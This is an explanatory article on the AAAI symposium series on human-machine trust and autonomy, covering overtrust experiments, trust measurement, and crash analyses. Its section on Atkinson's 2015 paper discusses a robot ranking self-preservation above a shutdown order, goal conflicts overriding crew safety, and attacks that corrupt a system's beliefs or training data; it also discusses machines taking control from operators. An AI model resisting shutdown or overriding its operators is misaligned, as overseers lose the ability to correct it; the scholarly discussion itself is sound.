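# The AAAI symposia on autonomy, trust and interdependence led by Lawless, Mittu and Sofge, 2014–2021

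## How the series began, and its first volume on trust in machines (2014)

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, holds several small symposia each spring at the same time and place. Each has its own theme and lasts about two and a half days. AAAI (2018) says the format allows more time for feedback than a one-day workshop, and encourages speculative work and work in progress as well as finished results. From 2014 to 2021 William Lawless, of the mathematics and psychology departments at Paine College in Augusta, Georgia, ran a series in this format on how people and autonomous machines can work as teams. His regular partners were Ranjeev Mittu, who headed a branch for information management at the US Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, and Donald Sofge, from the same laboratory's centre for applied AI research.

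The navy had a practical reason to take part. In the early 2010s it took several people to operate one unmanned system, and Department of Defense roadmaps called for one person to supervise several machines instead. *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Mittu, Sofge and colleagues, 2016), the book of the first symposium, collected some of the worries about this plan. In one chapter, Gavin Taylor of the US Naval Academy, writing with Mittu and two others from the navy laboratory, describes how a supervisor who relies too heavily on the machines grows complacent and misses their errors, while one who keeps seeing false alarms stops believing them and then ignores the real ones.

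Taylor and colleagues proposed to help the supervisor with a tool from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. The tool is the value function, which gives the total reward a system can expect from its present state *s* onwards:

V\*(s) = R(s) + γ max<sub>a</sub> ∫ p(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ds′

Here R(s) is the reward for being in the current state, p is the probability that action *a* leads to the next state *s′*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the value for one drone out of six drops, that drone is probably heading for failure, and the supervisor knows to check it. The estimate can be fairly rough because it only has to direct the supervisor's attention, not fly the aircraft.

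The army had a parallel aim, robots that could work in a team with soldiers.

Three terms recur throughout the series. Autonomy is a machine's ability to choose its actions in situations its designers did not script. It comes in degrees. An autopilot, for example, can make fine-grained decisions while a person sets the mission. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a machine when something is at risk. Interdependence, the idea Lawless cared about most, is mutual dependence in which each member's behaviour changes with the actual or expected behaviour of the others.

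Mittu and colleagues illustrate interdependence with the elk of Yellowstone National Park. Without wolves, elk eat young aspens down to the soil. When wolves are near, the elk take a bite or two, look up and move on, so the trees grow tall enough to reproduce. A conventional model, in which a predator meets its prey at random and either eats it or does not, would miss this effect, because the elk respond to the possibility of wolves even when none attacks. The editors argue that members of human teams also adjust to what the others might do, and that machines cannot properly join such teams until someone can describe this process mathematically, which Lawless tried to do with his own equations.

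The series ran to eight editions, and its books came from three publishers.

| Year | Symposium | Organisers (from 2017, the leading three) | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | The Intersection of Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems | Burke, Wagner, Sofge, Lawless | *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Springer) |
| 2015 | Foundations of Autonomy and Its (Cyber) Threats: From Individuals to Interdependence | Mittu, Taylor, Sofge, Lawless | *Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence: A Threat or Savior?* (Springer) |
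| 2016 | AI and the Mitigation of Human Error: Anomalies, Team Metrics and Thermodynamics | Mittu, Taylor, Sofge, Lawless | The same volume as for 2015 |
| 2017 | Computational Context: Why It's Important, What It Means, and Can It Be Computed? | Lawless, Mittu, Sofge | *Computational Context* (CRC Press) |
| 2018 | Artificial Intelligence for the Internet of Everything | Lawless, Mittu, Sofge | *Artificial Intelligence for the Internet of Everything* (Elsevier) |
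| 2019 | Artificial Intelligence, Autonomous Machines, and Human Awareness: User Interventions, Intuition and Mutually Constructed Context | Lawless, Mittu, Sofge | *Human-Machine Shared Contexts* (Elsevier) |
| 2020 | AI Welcomes Systems Engineering: Towards the Science of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Teams | Lawless, Mittu, Sofge | *Systems Engineering and Artificial Intelligence* (Springer) |
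| 2021 | Leveraging Systems Engineering to Realize Synergistic AI/Machine-Learning Capabilities | Lawless, Mittu, Sofge | *Engineering Artificially Intelligent Systems* (Springer) |

### From "Trust and Autonomous Systems" to robust intelligence

The series had a forerunner in "Trust and Autonomous Systems", a symposium that Sofge and Lawless chaired in Palo Alto in March 2013 with the language technologist Geert-Jan Kruijff. In their preface, Sofge, Kruijff and Lawless (2013) observed that the meaning of trust depends on the machine. Trust in an aircraft's flight control system may mean that it meets strict engineering criteria, while trust in a driverless car also includes expecting it to cope with a child running into the street or a flat tyre.

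Enough interest remained to hold a second meeting at Stanford on 24–26 March 2014. Jennifer Burke of Boeing and Alan Wagner of the Georgia Tech Research Institute chaired it with Sofge and Lawless. Mittu gave a keynote and later became the first editor of the book.

The new element was "robust intelligence", a term the US National Science Foundation also used for one of its funding programmes. The organisers admitted that it was hard to define. Their working idea was a system that learns, adapts and applies its experience, and so can cope with occasional surprises. They gave the example of a self-driving vehicle that can warn its passenger about places where it should not drive. Such a vehicle is arguably more robust than one without the warning, and the question for the meeting was whether people would trust it more. The call for papers also covered what a robust team is, how to measure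 trust between people and machines, how a machine might come to trust its operator, and whether thermodynamics could supply a model of intelligence.

Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2014) write in *Reports of the 2014 AAAI Spring Symposium Series* that participants were still debating in side discussions what robust intelligence meant. Satyandra Gupta, a programme director at the National Science Foundation, pointed out that researchers usually make a system robust by letting it learn, but that military leaders tend to avoid machines that learn because they do not trust them.

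The book appeared in 2016 with twelve chapters, and its editors acknowledge that it and the symposium had diverged by then. The chapters vary widely in subject. One analyses data from a wind farm, and another compares an artist's mandala with one generated from the author's chaos equations. Lawless and Sofge set out their own theory in the last chapter. The chapters most useful to a reader today don't use that theory, and all of them address the narrower problem of how to find out whether a person trusts a robot and whether the person should.

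### Following a robot out of a fire

Paul Robinette, Wagner and Ayanna Howard, all at Georgia Tech, wanted to use robots to guide people out of burning buildings. They first needed a test for whether a situation calls for trust, and they took it from game theory (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2016). Suppose that relying on a partner pays $2,000 if the partner does its part and nothing otherwise, while acting alone pays $400 either way. Choosing to rely on the partner is then an act of trust, because the outcome depends on the partner. If every combination pays $2,000, nothing is at risk and the choice requires no trust.

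They turned such payoff tables into short stories about Alice and Bob and asked 128 people online whether the choice in each story showed trust. Responses agreed with the definition in 93% of 640 cases where it called for trust, but in only 66% of 896 cases where it did not. Some participants invented reasons for what they had read. When Bob made a choice that was certain to lose $2,000, one participant attributed it to his friendship with Alice, which the story never mentions. In the early versions, words such as "invest" and "hire" alone were enough to make people see trust, so the researchers replaced them with more neutral ones.

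The next experiments put participants in the position of the person at risk. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, had to find their way out of a virtual maze and could choose to have a robot guide them. After one round with a good or a bad guide, they chose again. At first the stake was a $1 bonus that shrank over time. People whose robot had guided them badly reported less trust in it but still followed it again. Many thought a poor guide was better than none. A few believed that a bad robot in the first round made a fast one more likely in the second.

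The team then dropped the bonus and told participants that they were in an emergency and had 30 seconds to get out alive. This time, the trust participants reported largely matched what they did. The correlation between following the robot and reporting trust in it was 0.66 in the first round and 0.75 in the second, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the robot failed as a guide, use of it in the second round fell by half.

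Half still took it again, and the pilot studies had already shown that it is hard to make a robot look unreliable. One participant spent almost 12 minutes following a robot that searched everywhere except the corridor with the exit, continuing long after the bonus had run out. When another robot kept driving into a wall, people took the collisions as a signal that it had found the way out. Of all the findings from the 11 experiments, which had 770 participants, this one worried the authors most.

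They followed it up with a real robot and artificial smoke. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), 42 volunteers, mostly students, each followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room to fill in a survey. A hidden researcher steered the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. For others, it stopped, and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. Then smoke filled the hallway and the alarm went off. The robot stood outside the door, lit up and pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway everyone had come in through.

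Robinette, Li and colleagues reported the result in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it perform badly minutes before. In further trials, the robot made obvious mistakes during the emergency. People then began to question it, but some still followed its directions towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

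This is overtrust, relying on a machine more than its abilities or the risk of the situation warrant. The researchers guessed that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. The volunteers, who were taking part in a study in a university building, may instead have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm. They might also reasonably have expected a robot with "Emergency" painted on its side to be better at handling fires than at finding conference rooms. A bad guide lost half its followers in the virtual maze, and this contrast suggests that the physical setting mattered a great deal.

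In a chapter of the series' next book, *Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence* (Lawless, Mittu and colleagues, 2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner argued that people can overtrust a robot by misjudging what it is able or trying to do, or how dangerous the situation is. These errors need different remedies. A robot that displays its limits helps with the first but does not help someone who doubts that the fire is real. The chapter also reports that after a robot had broken trust, a well-timed statement from it could persuade a participant to follow it again. In *Overtrust in the Robotic Age*, Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018) added that people may credit a robot with knowledge it does not have.

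Later work offers firmer evidence that people follow robots in emergencies than of why they do. In *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), Wagner and colleagues conceded that they still did not know how much depended on a person's prior attitude to automation, the kind of emergency or how human the robot looked. In the experiment behind *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm on 112 unsuspecting subjects, and about 95% followed a robot to a more distant, less familiar exit. That rate of compliance is striking, but it is weaker evidence of overtrust, because following a robot to a working exit is not a mistake.

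By 2026 the finding had begun to change what some engineers want evacuation robots to do. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) lists overtrust, legal liability and ethical concerns among the reasons for abandoning robot guides. It proposes a robot that keeps out of evacuees' way instead.

### A questionnaire for trust in robots

Most studies of trust in robots had relied on a single question, or on questionnaires designed to measure trust in other people or in automation generally. Kristin Schaefer, of the US Army Research Laboratory, developed a questionnaire specifically for robots, the Trust Perception Scale-HRI (human-robot interaction). Schaefer (2016) began with more than 700 articles and two studies of pictures. In the first study, 161 people rated 63 photographs of real robots without any direct information about what the robots could do. How intelligent the robot looked, how much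 it looked like a robot, and the rater's unease about robots' social influence together explained 45% of the variation in how trustworthy it seemed. People evidently form an opinion of a robot before they encounter it, which is why the scale is meant to be used both before and after an encounter.

From this material Schaefer wrote 156 statements, half positive and half negative, and gave them to 159 students. Principal component analysis, a method for finding groups of answers that rise and fall together, produced four usable groups, which covered only about 31% of the variation. Schaefer cut statements that fitted no group, drew lopsided answers or repeated their opposites, but kept a few for theoretical reasons, leaving 73. In the new format, respondents estimate what percentage of the time the robot will, for example, be reliable or make sensible decisions.

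Eleven experts on robots, automation or trust then judged each item. Schaefer scored their verdicts with Lawshe's content validity ratio,

CVR = (n<sub>e</sub> − N/2) / (N/2)

in which N is the number of experts and n<sub>e</sub> the number who call the item extremely important. The cut-off of 0.59 meant that nine of the eleven had to agree. Fourteen items passed, among them "dependable", "predictable" and "follow directions", and they became the short form. Another 24 that the experts thought merely important stayed in, as did four ("friendly", "pleasant", "conscious", "lifelike") that might matter more as robots become more sociable.

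Two experiments tested the result. In the first, 81 students watched a simulated military robot look for human targets behind a building. Their trust rose after the robot reported every target and fell below its starting point after it reported only a quarter of them. Scores on two items never changed, and dropping those items left the final 40. Every student saw the good performance first, so the order could explain some of the fall in trust.

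In the second experiment, 21 students steered a soldier through a virtual town alongside a robot that sometimes got stuck. The new scale correlated well with an established checklist for trust in automation, at 0.62 before the task and about 0.86 after it, which is the best evidence that it measures trust. The average score on the new scale fell from 60.6 before the task to 49.9 after it, while the checklist average stayed near 72. Schaefer concludes that the new scale picks up something the checklist misses. That may be right, but the new scale's average was only slightly lower after a robot that failed at four obstacles in five (46.7) than after one that failed at one in five (49.9). The sample is also too small to settle the question.

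Researchers use the scale widely enough that it appears in reviews, and they adapt it freely. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) lists it among the field's validated instruments, but reports that only 20.6% of the studies reviewed used a validated instrument, while 26.5% made up their own questions. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) used the 14-item form at five points in one experiment to follow trust as it broke and recovered, much as Schaefer intended. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) used twelve items, including one that asks directly how often the robot was "trustworthy", together with a second trust scale. *The Influence of Robot Facial Expression and Inclusion Behavior on Rapport*, a study with older adults, used 15 items rated from 1 to 6. Scores from such different versions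 are hard to compare, and Schaefer's validation covers only the original forms.

Part of the confusion comes from the chapter. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) notes that Schaefer never defines trust there, and reports identifying only 11 of the 14 short-form items. The other three, "function successfully", "malfunction" and "have errors", appear in the earlier list of the experts' choices but are not marked in the final table. The lack of a definition is the more serious gap. In the maze experiments with a cash bonus, people reported less trust but followed the robot anyway, so a questionnaire alone may be a poor guide to what its respondents will do.

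### Estimating trust from the operator's behaviour

A questionnaire also needs somebody with the time to fill it in, and an operator in the middle of a mission has none. Michael Floyd and Michael Drinkwater of Knexus Research, with David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory, therefore looked for a way to let the robot estimate its operator's trust from the ordinary course of work. They call this an inverse trust metric, because the usual measures in computing work out how far an agent should trust others. Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha (2016) rely on earlier findings that a robot's performance is the strongest influence on trust in it. While the robot uses a behaviour B, it keeps a running total over the *n* commands it receives:

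Trust<sub>B</sub> = Σ<sub>i=1…n</sub> w<sub>i</sub> × cmd<sub>i</sub>

Each cmd<sub>i</sub> is +1 if the robot completes the task and −1 if it fails or the operator interrupts it. The weight w<sub>i</sub> makes serious errors count for more; in one test, missing a bomb counted three times as much as any other failure. The robot keeps its behaviour when the total reaches +5 and switches to another when it reaches −5.

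The robot chooses its next behaviour using its record of earlier attempts. It stores every rejected behaviour with the time it took to fail, on the assumption that one which lasted longer was closer to what the operator wanted. Once it finds an acceptable behaviour, it saves the whole search as a case. With a new operator, it compares the failures so far with those in its saved cases. If an earlier operator rejected similar behaviours after similar times, the robot tries the behaviour that satisfied that operator. If no case fits, it makes a small random change to the least bad behaviour it has tried.

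Floyd and colleagues tested this on a simulated ground vehicle. In the simpler task, the vehicle drove to a flag and could vary its speed and its distance from obstacles, which gave 400 combinations. In the harder task, it also searched for explosives and could vary its scanning time and scanning distance too, which gave 16,000. The simulated operators had different priorities. One that cared about speed had a 95% chance of interrupting the robot if it was late, but only a 5% chance if it hit something.

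Over 500 trials with the speed-minded operator in the driving task, random search tried an average of 20.3 behaviours before finding an acceptable one, compared with 1.6 for the version with stored cases. In the search for explosives, the averages were 344.5 and 9.9. The advantage held when operators changed at random and the robot was not told which one it had. The trials also produced results that the robot's designers would not have guessed. For example, keeping 0.9 metres from obstacles never satisfied the operators who wanted speed, although 0.8 and 1.0 did, because at 0.9 the planned route ran through a gap so narrow that the vehicle had to slow down.

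All of these operators were programs that interrupted by a fixed rule. The planned studies would use people, who may also interrupt to deal with something more urgent, and the metric would count that as distrust. The Georgia Tech experiments suggest a worse problem, because the person who followed a lost robot for 12 minutes did not interrupt it. A robot that fails to detect its own mistakes would treat the lack of interruption as a sign that all was well.

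## From AI as a threat to context shared with machines (2015–2019)

The 2014 symposium dealt mostly with accidental machine failures. The next one, at Stanford on 23–25 March 2015, also covered how someone might deliberately cause a machine to fail. It was one of seven symposia that AAAI ran there that week, according to Agarwal, Andrist and colleagues in *Reports on the 2015 AAAI Spring Symposium Series*. Several talks covered familiar security problems, such as detecting intruders on a wireless network. David Atkinson, of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, asked what an attacker could do to the intelligent machine itself.

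### Faults that come with autonomy (2015)

In *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines*, Atkinson (2015) started from fictional robots that run amok, especially HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Atkinson asked whether any of their failures could really happen and concluded that a few probably could.

The argument rests on the fact that an autonomous system faces far too many possible actions and outcomes to examine them all. It therefore settles for a good-enough choice and uses rules of thumb to direct its computing time to whatever seems to matter most. Atkinson conjectured that this rationing of time, memory and information is the main source of faults that other software does not have. An attacker might exploit any of these faults.

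Attention is the simplest case. An autonomous system needs a mechanism that interrupts its current work when something more urgent comes up. An attacker who can trigger that mechanism can keep distracting the system from its real task with trivial ones.

Goals can also conflict, and no planning program can be guaranteed to find every conflict beforehand, because the computation would take too long. HAL has an explicit, secret order to investigate an object near Jupiter and a standing policy of protecting the crew. When the two conflict, HAL drops the policy and kills the crew. Atkinson thought an adversary might cause such a conflict deliberately. A similar fault could arise without an adversary. Designers may give a rescue or battlefield robot the goal of preserving itself, and in some situations the robot could rank that goal above an order to shut down. An ordinary procedure for ranking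 goals is enough to produce this behavior, though it would look like self-awareness to an onlooker.

Beliefs are a third target. A system that learns has to withdraw old conclusions when new evidence contradicts them, without revising them for every new piece of data. Some systems justify their conclusions in dialogue, and an adversary could undermine their beliefs with bad but persuasive arguments, such as an appeal to authority. False beliefs could then produce any of the faults in a system's goals. An adversary could also exploit training data, since the order and frequency of examples affect what a machine learns. In a group of machines, one corrupted member might cause all the others to behave harmfully, much as panic spreads through a crowd.

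The paper describes no actual attack and reports no experiment. Its comparison with mental illness adds little, because the limits on computing explain the faults without it. Programmers already knew many of the faults, as Atkinson acknowledged, but the paper added the proposal to treat them as security holes. Atkinson's worry about persuasion looks especially well founded now that people routinely talk language models out of their instructions.

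Atkinson rejected as a remedy tight external limits on what a machine may do, because he thought they would sacrifice the main benefit of autonomy. Testing is much harder without such limits, though, because nobody can check a nearly infinite number of possible states.

### The book's answer to "threat or savior?"

Springer published one volume for the 2015 and 2016 meetings, *Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence: A Threat or Savior?* In it, Signe Redfield of the Naval Research Laboratory and Mae Seto of Defence Research and Development Canada examine verification, which means showing that a system meets its specification. They associate autonomy with robots that sense and move through the physical world, and AI with abstract problem solving, though a robot may use AI to find its way and an AI system may use a robot to carry out a solution. They review the existing verification tools for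 gaps. According to the summary by Lawless and colleagues, they find more unexplored problems than research programmes to explore them, and conclude that the field is not yet mature. This supports Atkinson's doubts about testing, although an engineer cannot tell from a list of gaps which ones make a particular machine unsafe.

Douglas Summers-Stay of the Army Research Laboratory addresses a narrower danger, a machine that does what somebody asked but causes harm along the way. A planner with a simple model of the world cannot foresee side effects that the model leaves out. One remedy is to write common sense into a knowledge base, fact by fact, but researchers have found this too difficult after many years of trying. Another is to use a semantic vector space. A program processes a large body of text and assigns each word a position, so that words with related meanings lie close together.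 The space captures fine shades of meaning and supports analogies, but it is unreliable, poorly understood and biased by its source texts.

Summers-Stay proposes combining a knowledge base with a vector space of words. Suppose a robot plans to put out a fire in a library with water. Its knowledge base may have no rule about water and books, but the vector space places "water" near "damage" and "books" near "paper", which gives the planner a reason to look further. The combination could widen the range of consequences a machine checks, but it would not by itself show which of them will happen, because words that occur together in text may not be cause and effect.

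The title's larger question gets much less attention. In their introduction, the editors note that the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Bill Gates had warned of AI as a threat to humanity's existence. In response, Lawless and colleagues cite a 2016 article in which Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that experts did not see superintelligent AI as such a threat. They add little argument of their own there, and do not say which step in the warnings they think is wrong.

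In the last chapter, Lawless and Sofge call claims about dangerous robots "extraordinary" and note that predictions often fail, including those about the 2016 US presidential election. This is a reason for modesty about any forecast, including a reassuring one. They also predict that without a mathematical command of interdependence, AI will never match people at innovation or at solving difficult problems. Later AI systems have not borne out this prediction. In the same book, Catherine Tessier of ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, argues that images of robots with human-like intentions distract the public from the technical reality and from the more immediate problem of how people and robots should divide control.

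### When the human is the one who fails (2016)

On 21–23 March 2016, the same four organisers returned to Stanford with a meeting on AI as a remedy for human error. One of their examples was Germanwings Flight 9525, whose copilot had locked the captain out of the cockpit and flown the aircraft into the French Alps on the second day of the 2015 symposium, killing all 150 people aboard. Others were the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig, which exploded in 2010. The small meeting had four invited talks and four regular ones, including one by Lawless on the "thermodynamics of teams".

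The organisers argued that human error is a primary cause of accidents in many industries, so AI could save lives by preventing it. This inference is weaker than it looks, because accident reports record the mistakes people made but not the machine failures that people caught in time. In the book, Stephen Russell, Ira Moskowitz and Adrienne Raglin expect people to get more and more of their information through AI, and warn that this will create new errors wherever the machine's function does not match what the person intends.

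In the Germanwings crash, the aircraft worked properly and followed the copilot's commands. Saving the passengers would have required the aircraft to override him. Lawless and colleagues ask whether and how AI should intervene once a team has gone wrong, which is a harder question than whether a machine should give advice. They also note that airline pilots reject the idea of being replaced by AI.

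Tessier's chapter treats this as a matter of shared authority. Control may pass between a robot and its operator, or between one machine and another, and designers have to decide in advance who holds it, when it is transferred and who is responsible afterwards. Tessier asks when a robot should be able to take control from a person, and how it should behave when every available choice violates some moral value. This approach is more useful than choosing between human and machine, because an aircraft could have the authority to refuse one kind of command without having charge of the flight. Even a narrow rule needs exceptions. A ban on descending towards open ground would have stopped the Germanwings copilot, but it might also stop a pilot who has lost both engines and is looking for a field.

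The organisers later made a bet on the question. AI Magazine published it on 30 September 2019 in "The AI Bookie", a column for predictions about AI that someone can later judge true or false. Lawless bet that a machine would take control from a human operator, Mittu bet against it, and Sofge acted as referee. The public abstract of *Will a Self-Authorizing AI-Based System Take Control from a Human Operator?* describes only the column and gives no conditions or deadline for the bet. There is no known announcement of a result.

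In 2021 the column's editors, Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker, looked back on their first three full bets. They mention a bet about "autonomous weapons" and a bet that came from recruitment at the 2018 spring symposia. Both descriptions probably refer to this bet, since the other two concerned voice interfaces and data labelling. They name no winner. Their general method for settling bets was to count how many papers at major AI conferences supported each side, which would measure what researchers think rather than whether any machine had taken over.

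The outcome of the bet depends on its missing terms. Automatic emergency brakes already acted without the driver's permission when the bet was made, so on a loose reading Lawless had already won. If "self-authorizing" means that the machine decides for itself that it has the right to take over, regulators may never allow it.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 were new evidence against giving machines that power. In both, software acting on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Lawless (2019), in *The Interdependence of Autonomous Human-Machine Teams*, cites the crashes as a product of single-minded decisions. They also matter here because a machine that can override a failing human can override a competent one, and Atkinson's attackers would have good reason to make it do so.

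### Can a machine compute context? (2017 and 2018)

To tell an emergency landing from a suicide, a machine has to understand the situation in which somebody gives a command. The 2017 symposium addressed whether machines could calculate this context, and led to the book *Computational Context*. This is difficult for machine learning because a system learns from examples collected under particular conditions and may not detect when those conditions change.

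Two years later, the organisers and Laura Hiatt, also of the Naval Research Laboratory, introduced a special issue of AI Magazine. They wrote that machines increasingly need to work out context for themselves because events in war and on the road move faster than people can follow. They described the effects of interdependence on context as a research problem that had so far been intractable.

Contributors with narrower aims had more results to report. Manisha Mishra and colleagues studied decisions at sea, treating context as a changing set of features that affect search, routing and the use of resources. Kristin Schaefer, who devised the trust questionnaire, and three colleagues described army research in which context helps robots fill in missing information. Context is evidently easier to compute when designers already know which features matter, but the organisers wanted it most for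 surprises, where designers don't know this in advance.

The 2018 symposium extended the question to the "Internet of Everything", a network that links people and processes as well as devices. Its book was *Artificial Intelligence for the Internet of Everything*. More connections give a machine more information about its surroundings, but they also bring back the concerns of 2015. Michael Mylrea and Sri Nikhil Gupta Gourisetti had already described this trade-off for "smart" buildings in the volume edited by Lawless and colleagues. Networked controls and sensors save energy, but an intruder can attack each of them.

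### The Uber crash and shared context (2019)

The 2019 symposium added the human side. Its title referred to "human awareness" of autonomous machines and to "mutually constructed context", and its book was *Human-Machine Shared Contexts*. Shared context is an understanding of the situation that all members of a team hold and keep up to date for one another. Philip Cohen, Barbara Grosz and four others pointed out in a letter to AI Magazine that year that they and many colleagues had been arguing for three decades that machines should be teammates. The symposium's organisers could also point to a recent death as an example of what could happen without such teamwork.

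On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber had hired a safety driver to sit at the wheel and, as *The Problem of Autonomy* (2020) explains, expected the driver to intervene if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds from the car's recorded data. The sequence below follows Lawless's summary of the NTSB's final report in *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems* (2022).

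| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg. |
| 5.2 | The lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her. The software classified her as an unknown, stationary object. |
| 4.2 | The software changed this to a stationary vehicle and predicted that the car would miss it. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification switched between "other" and "vehicle". Each change erased the object's tracking history. |
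| 2.6 | The software classified her as a stationary bicycle and again predicted a miss. |
| 1.5 | It returned to an unknown, stationary object and a miss. |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle and predicted an unavoidable collision. A built-in delay then blocked any action for one second. |
| 0.2 | The delay ended and an alarm sounded. |
| 0.02 | The safety driver took control. |
| 0.7 after impact | The safety driver braked. |

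At 45 miles an hour, the system's top speed, a car covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds but only about 24 in 1.2.

The organisers have given two accounts of the braking. In 2019 they wrote that the car had selected its brakes 1.3 seconds before impact, but that Uber's engineers had disconnected them for a smoother ride. This account, which Lawless repeats in his article of that year, follows the NTSB's preliminary report of May 2018. The later account, in Lawless's 2022 review, agrees with the final report and is more reliable. The software recognised the hazard 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited out the delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms. By the end of the delay, avoiding Herzberg would have taken harder braking than the design allowed, so the system did not apply it. The safety equipment Uber had disabled was Volvo's own, whose radar used the same frequency as Uber's.

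The correction weakens the organisers' interpretation of the crash. In the 2019 version, the software correctly determined in time that the car should brake, but could not apply the brakes. This supported Lawless's claim that the car was "a poor teammate" because it had information that it did not pass on to the driver. According to the final report, the software detected an object but, for most of those six seconds, predicted that the car would miss it. If the software had reported its assessment to the driver at 2.6 seconds, the message would have been that there was a stationary bicycle ahead and no danger.

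Part of the criticism still holds. The car could have reported its uncertainty, since an object whose classification changes from vehicle to bicycle to unknown is worth checking. A warning at 4.2 seconds might have made the driver look up in time. The car's display had also required no response from the driver for almost 20 minutes, which probably encouraged complacency. But a car that reported every doubtful object would produce the kind of false alarms that Taylor and colleagues described.

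The investigators themselves placed most of the responsibility elsewhere. The driver was distracted by a personal phone. Herzberg had drugs in her blood and was crossing outside a crosswalk, where the software did not predict pedestrians' paths. Uber had inadequately assessed the risks of its tests, failed to check whether its drivers were paying attention, and removed a layer of protection by disabling Volvo's system. The NTSB judged Uber's safety culture inadequate overall. It also criticised the regulators, because federal safety assessments were voluntary and Arizona had taken no action of its own by the time of the report.

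Lawless sets aside "issues important to NTSB and the public" before attributing the crash to a lack of interdependence between car and driver. That is a legitimate choice of subject, but it leaves out the people who decided how the car would behave. Uber's repairs were ordinary engineering corrections, and none required the car to become a teammate. The company changed the software to keep an object's history and predict paths for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and it dealt with the one-second delay and the loss of Volvo's safety system.

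Better teamwork would also have had to overcome the complacency that people develop when they supervise a machine that usually works. JOLT Digest, a publication of Harvard's *Journal of Law and Technology*, calls the supervisor a "liability sponge" who takes the blame when the system fails.

Lawless suggests that the car should have detected the driver's complacency and stopped safely. This is a modest version of the takeover in the 2019 bet, and it is more practical than having a machine judge whether its operator means harm. A car that pulls over when its driver stops watching the road does not need to classify the object ahead as a vehicle, a bicycle or a person.

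## The theory of interdependence and its mathematics

When Lawless called the Uber car a poor teammate, he relied on a theory older than the symposium series. Its starting claim is that studying a team's members one at a time cannot show what the team will do. Lawless adds that people who fit together well spend little effort on holding the team together, which leaves more for the job, and that a team absorbed in its work is a poor judge of its own performance. These ideas are plausible, and the equations are meant to turn them into a science for building teams of people and machines.

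### Debate as a pair of operators (2013)

Lawless and Sofge (2013), in *Trust and Interdependence in Controlling Multi-Agent Multi-Tasking Autonomous Teams*, outlined the theory in two pages. They begin with entropy, a measure of uncertainty or disorder. In the version that Claude Shannon devised for communication, a system whose states have probabilities p<sub>i</sub> has an entropy, in bits, of

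H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>

For *n* equally likely states this becomes log<sub>2</sub> n, so a fair coin has 1 bit and a coin with two heads has 0.

Lawless and Sofge expected that describing people who depend on one another would require John von Neumann's version of the formula, devised for quantum states, rather than Shannon's. They had in mind bistability, in which a person can read one situation in two incompatible ways but hold only one reading at a time, as with the picture that is either a candlestick or two faces. They argued that two sides in politics, courtrooms and science likewise read the same facts differently in front of a neutral audience.

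They represented the two sides as operators, A and B. An operator is a mathematical instruction that changes whatever it acts on, and the order of two instructions can matter. The commutator, [A, B] = AB − BA, captures the difference. It is 0 when the sides agree, and when they disagree

[A, B] = iC

where i is the square root of −1 and C stands for a gap in knowledge of reality. Physicists write the same equation for the position and momentum of a particle, which cannot both have exact values. Lawless and Sofge also conjectured that democracies solve problems better than autocracies, because open competition between viewpoints produces new information.

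### Structure and output (2017)

Lawless and Sofge gave a much fuller account in the last chapter of the 2017 volume by Lawless and colleagues. People are bad at doing several tasks at once, so they form teams in which each member does one of them, as in baseball. In return they give up some independence. The chapter expresses this as a loss of degrees of freedom (dof), the number of ways in which a system can vary independently. Three strangers have three. A perfect team acts as a single unit and has one, which gives

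log(dof) = log 1 = 0

Lawless and Sofge treat this zero as the entropy of the team's structure. Least entropy production (LEP) is their term for the low entropy used to hold a well-fitted team's structure together. Maximum entropy production (MEP) is the high output of a team that can put its energy into its task. A divorcing couple is at the opposite extreme, since its structure is breaking up and it produces nothing.

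The link between structure and output comes from signal processing. A Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a mixture of frequencies. A short click contains a wide range of frequencies, while a nearly pure tone has to last a long time, and no signal can be both brief and narrow in its range. The chapter applies this to teams:

σ<sub>Skills</sub> × σ<sub>Interpretations</sub> ≥ 1/2

Here σ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Lawless and Sofge argue that as a team becomes surer of its skills, it becomes less sure how well those skills are working, and often needs a coach or consultant. They then replace skills with LEP and interpretations with MEP. As σ<sub>LEP</sub> goes to 0, σ<sub>MEP</sub> goes to infinity, so they conclude that the best-fitted teams can search most widely for solutions. They take the opposite limits to describe a dysfunctional team, which they associate with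 suppression and forced consensus.

### The quantum-like version (2020)

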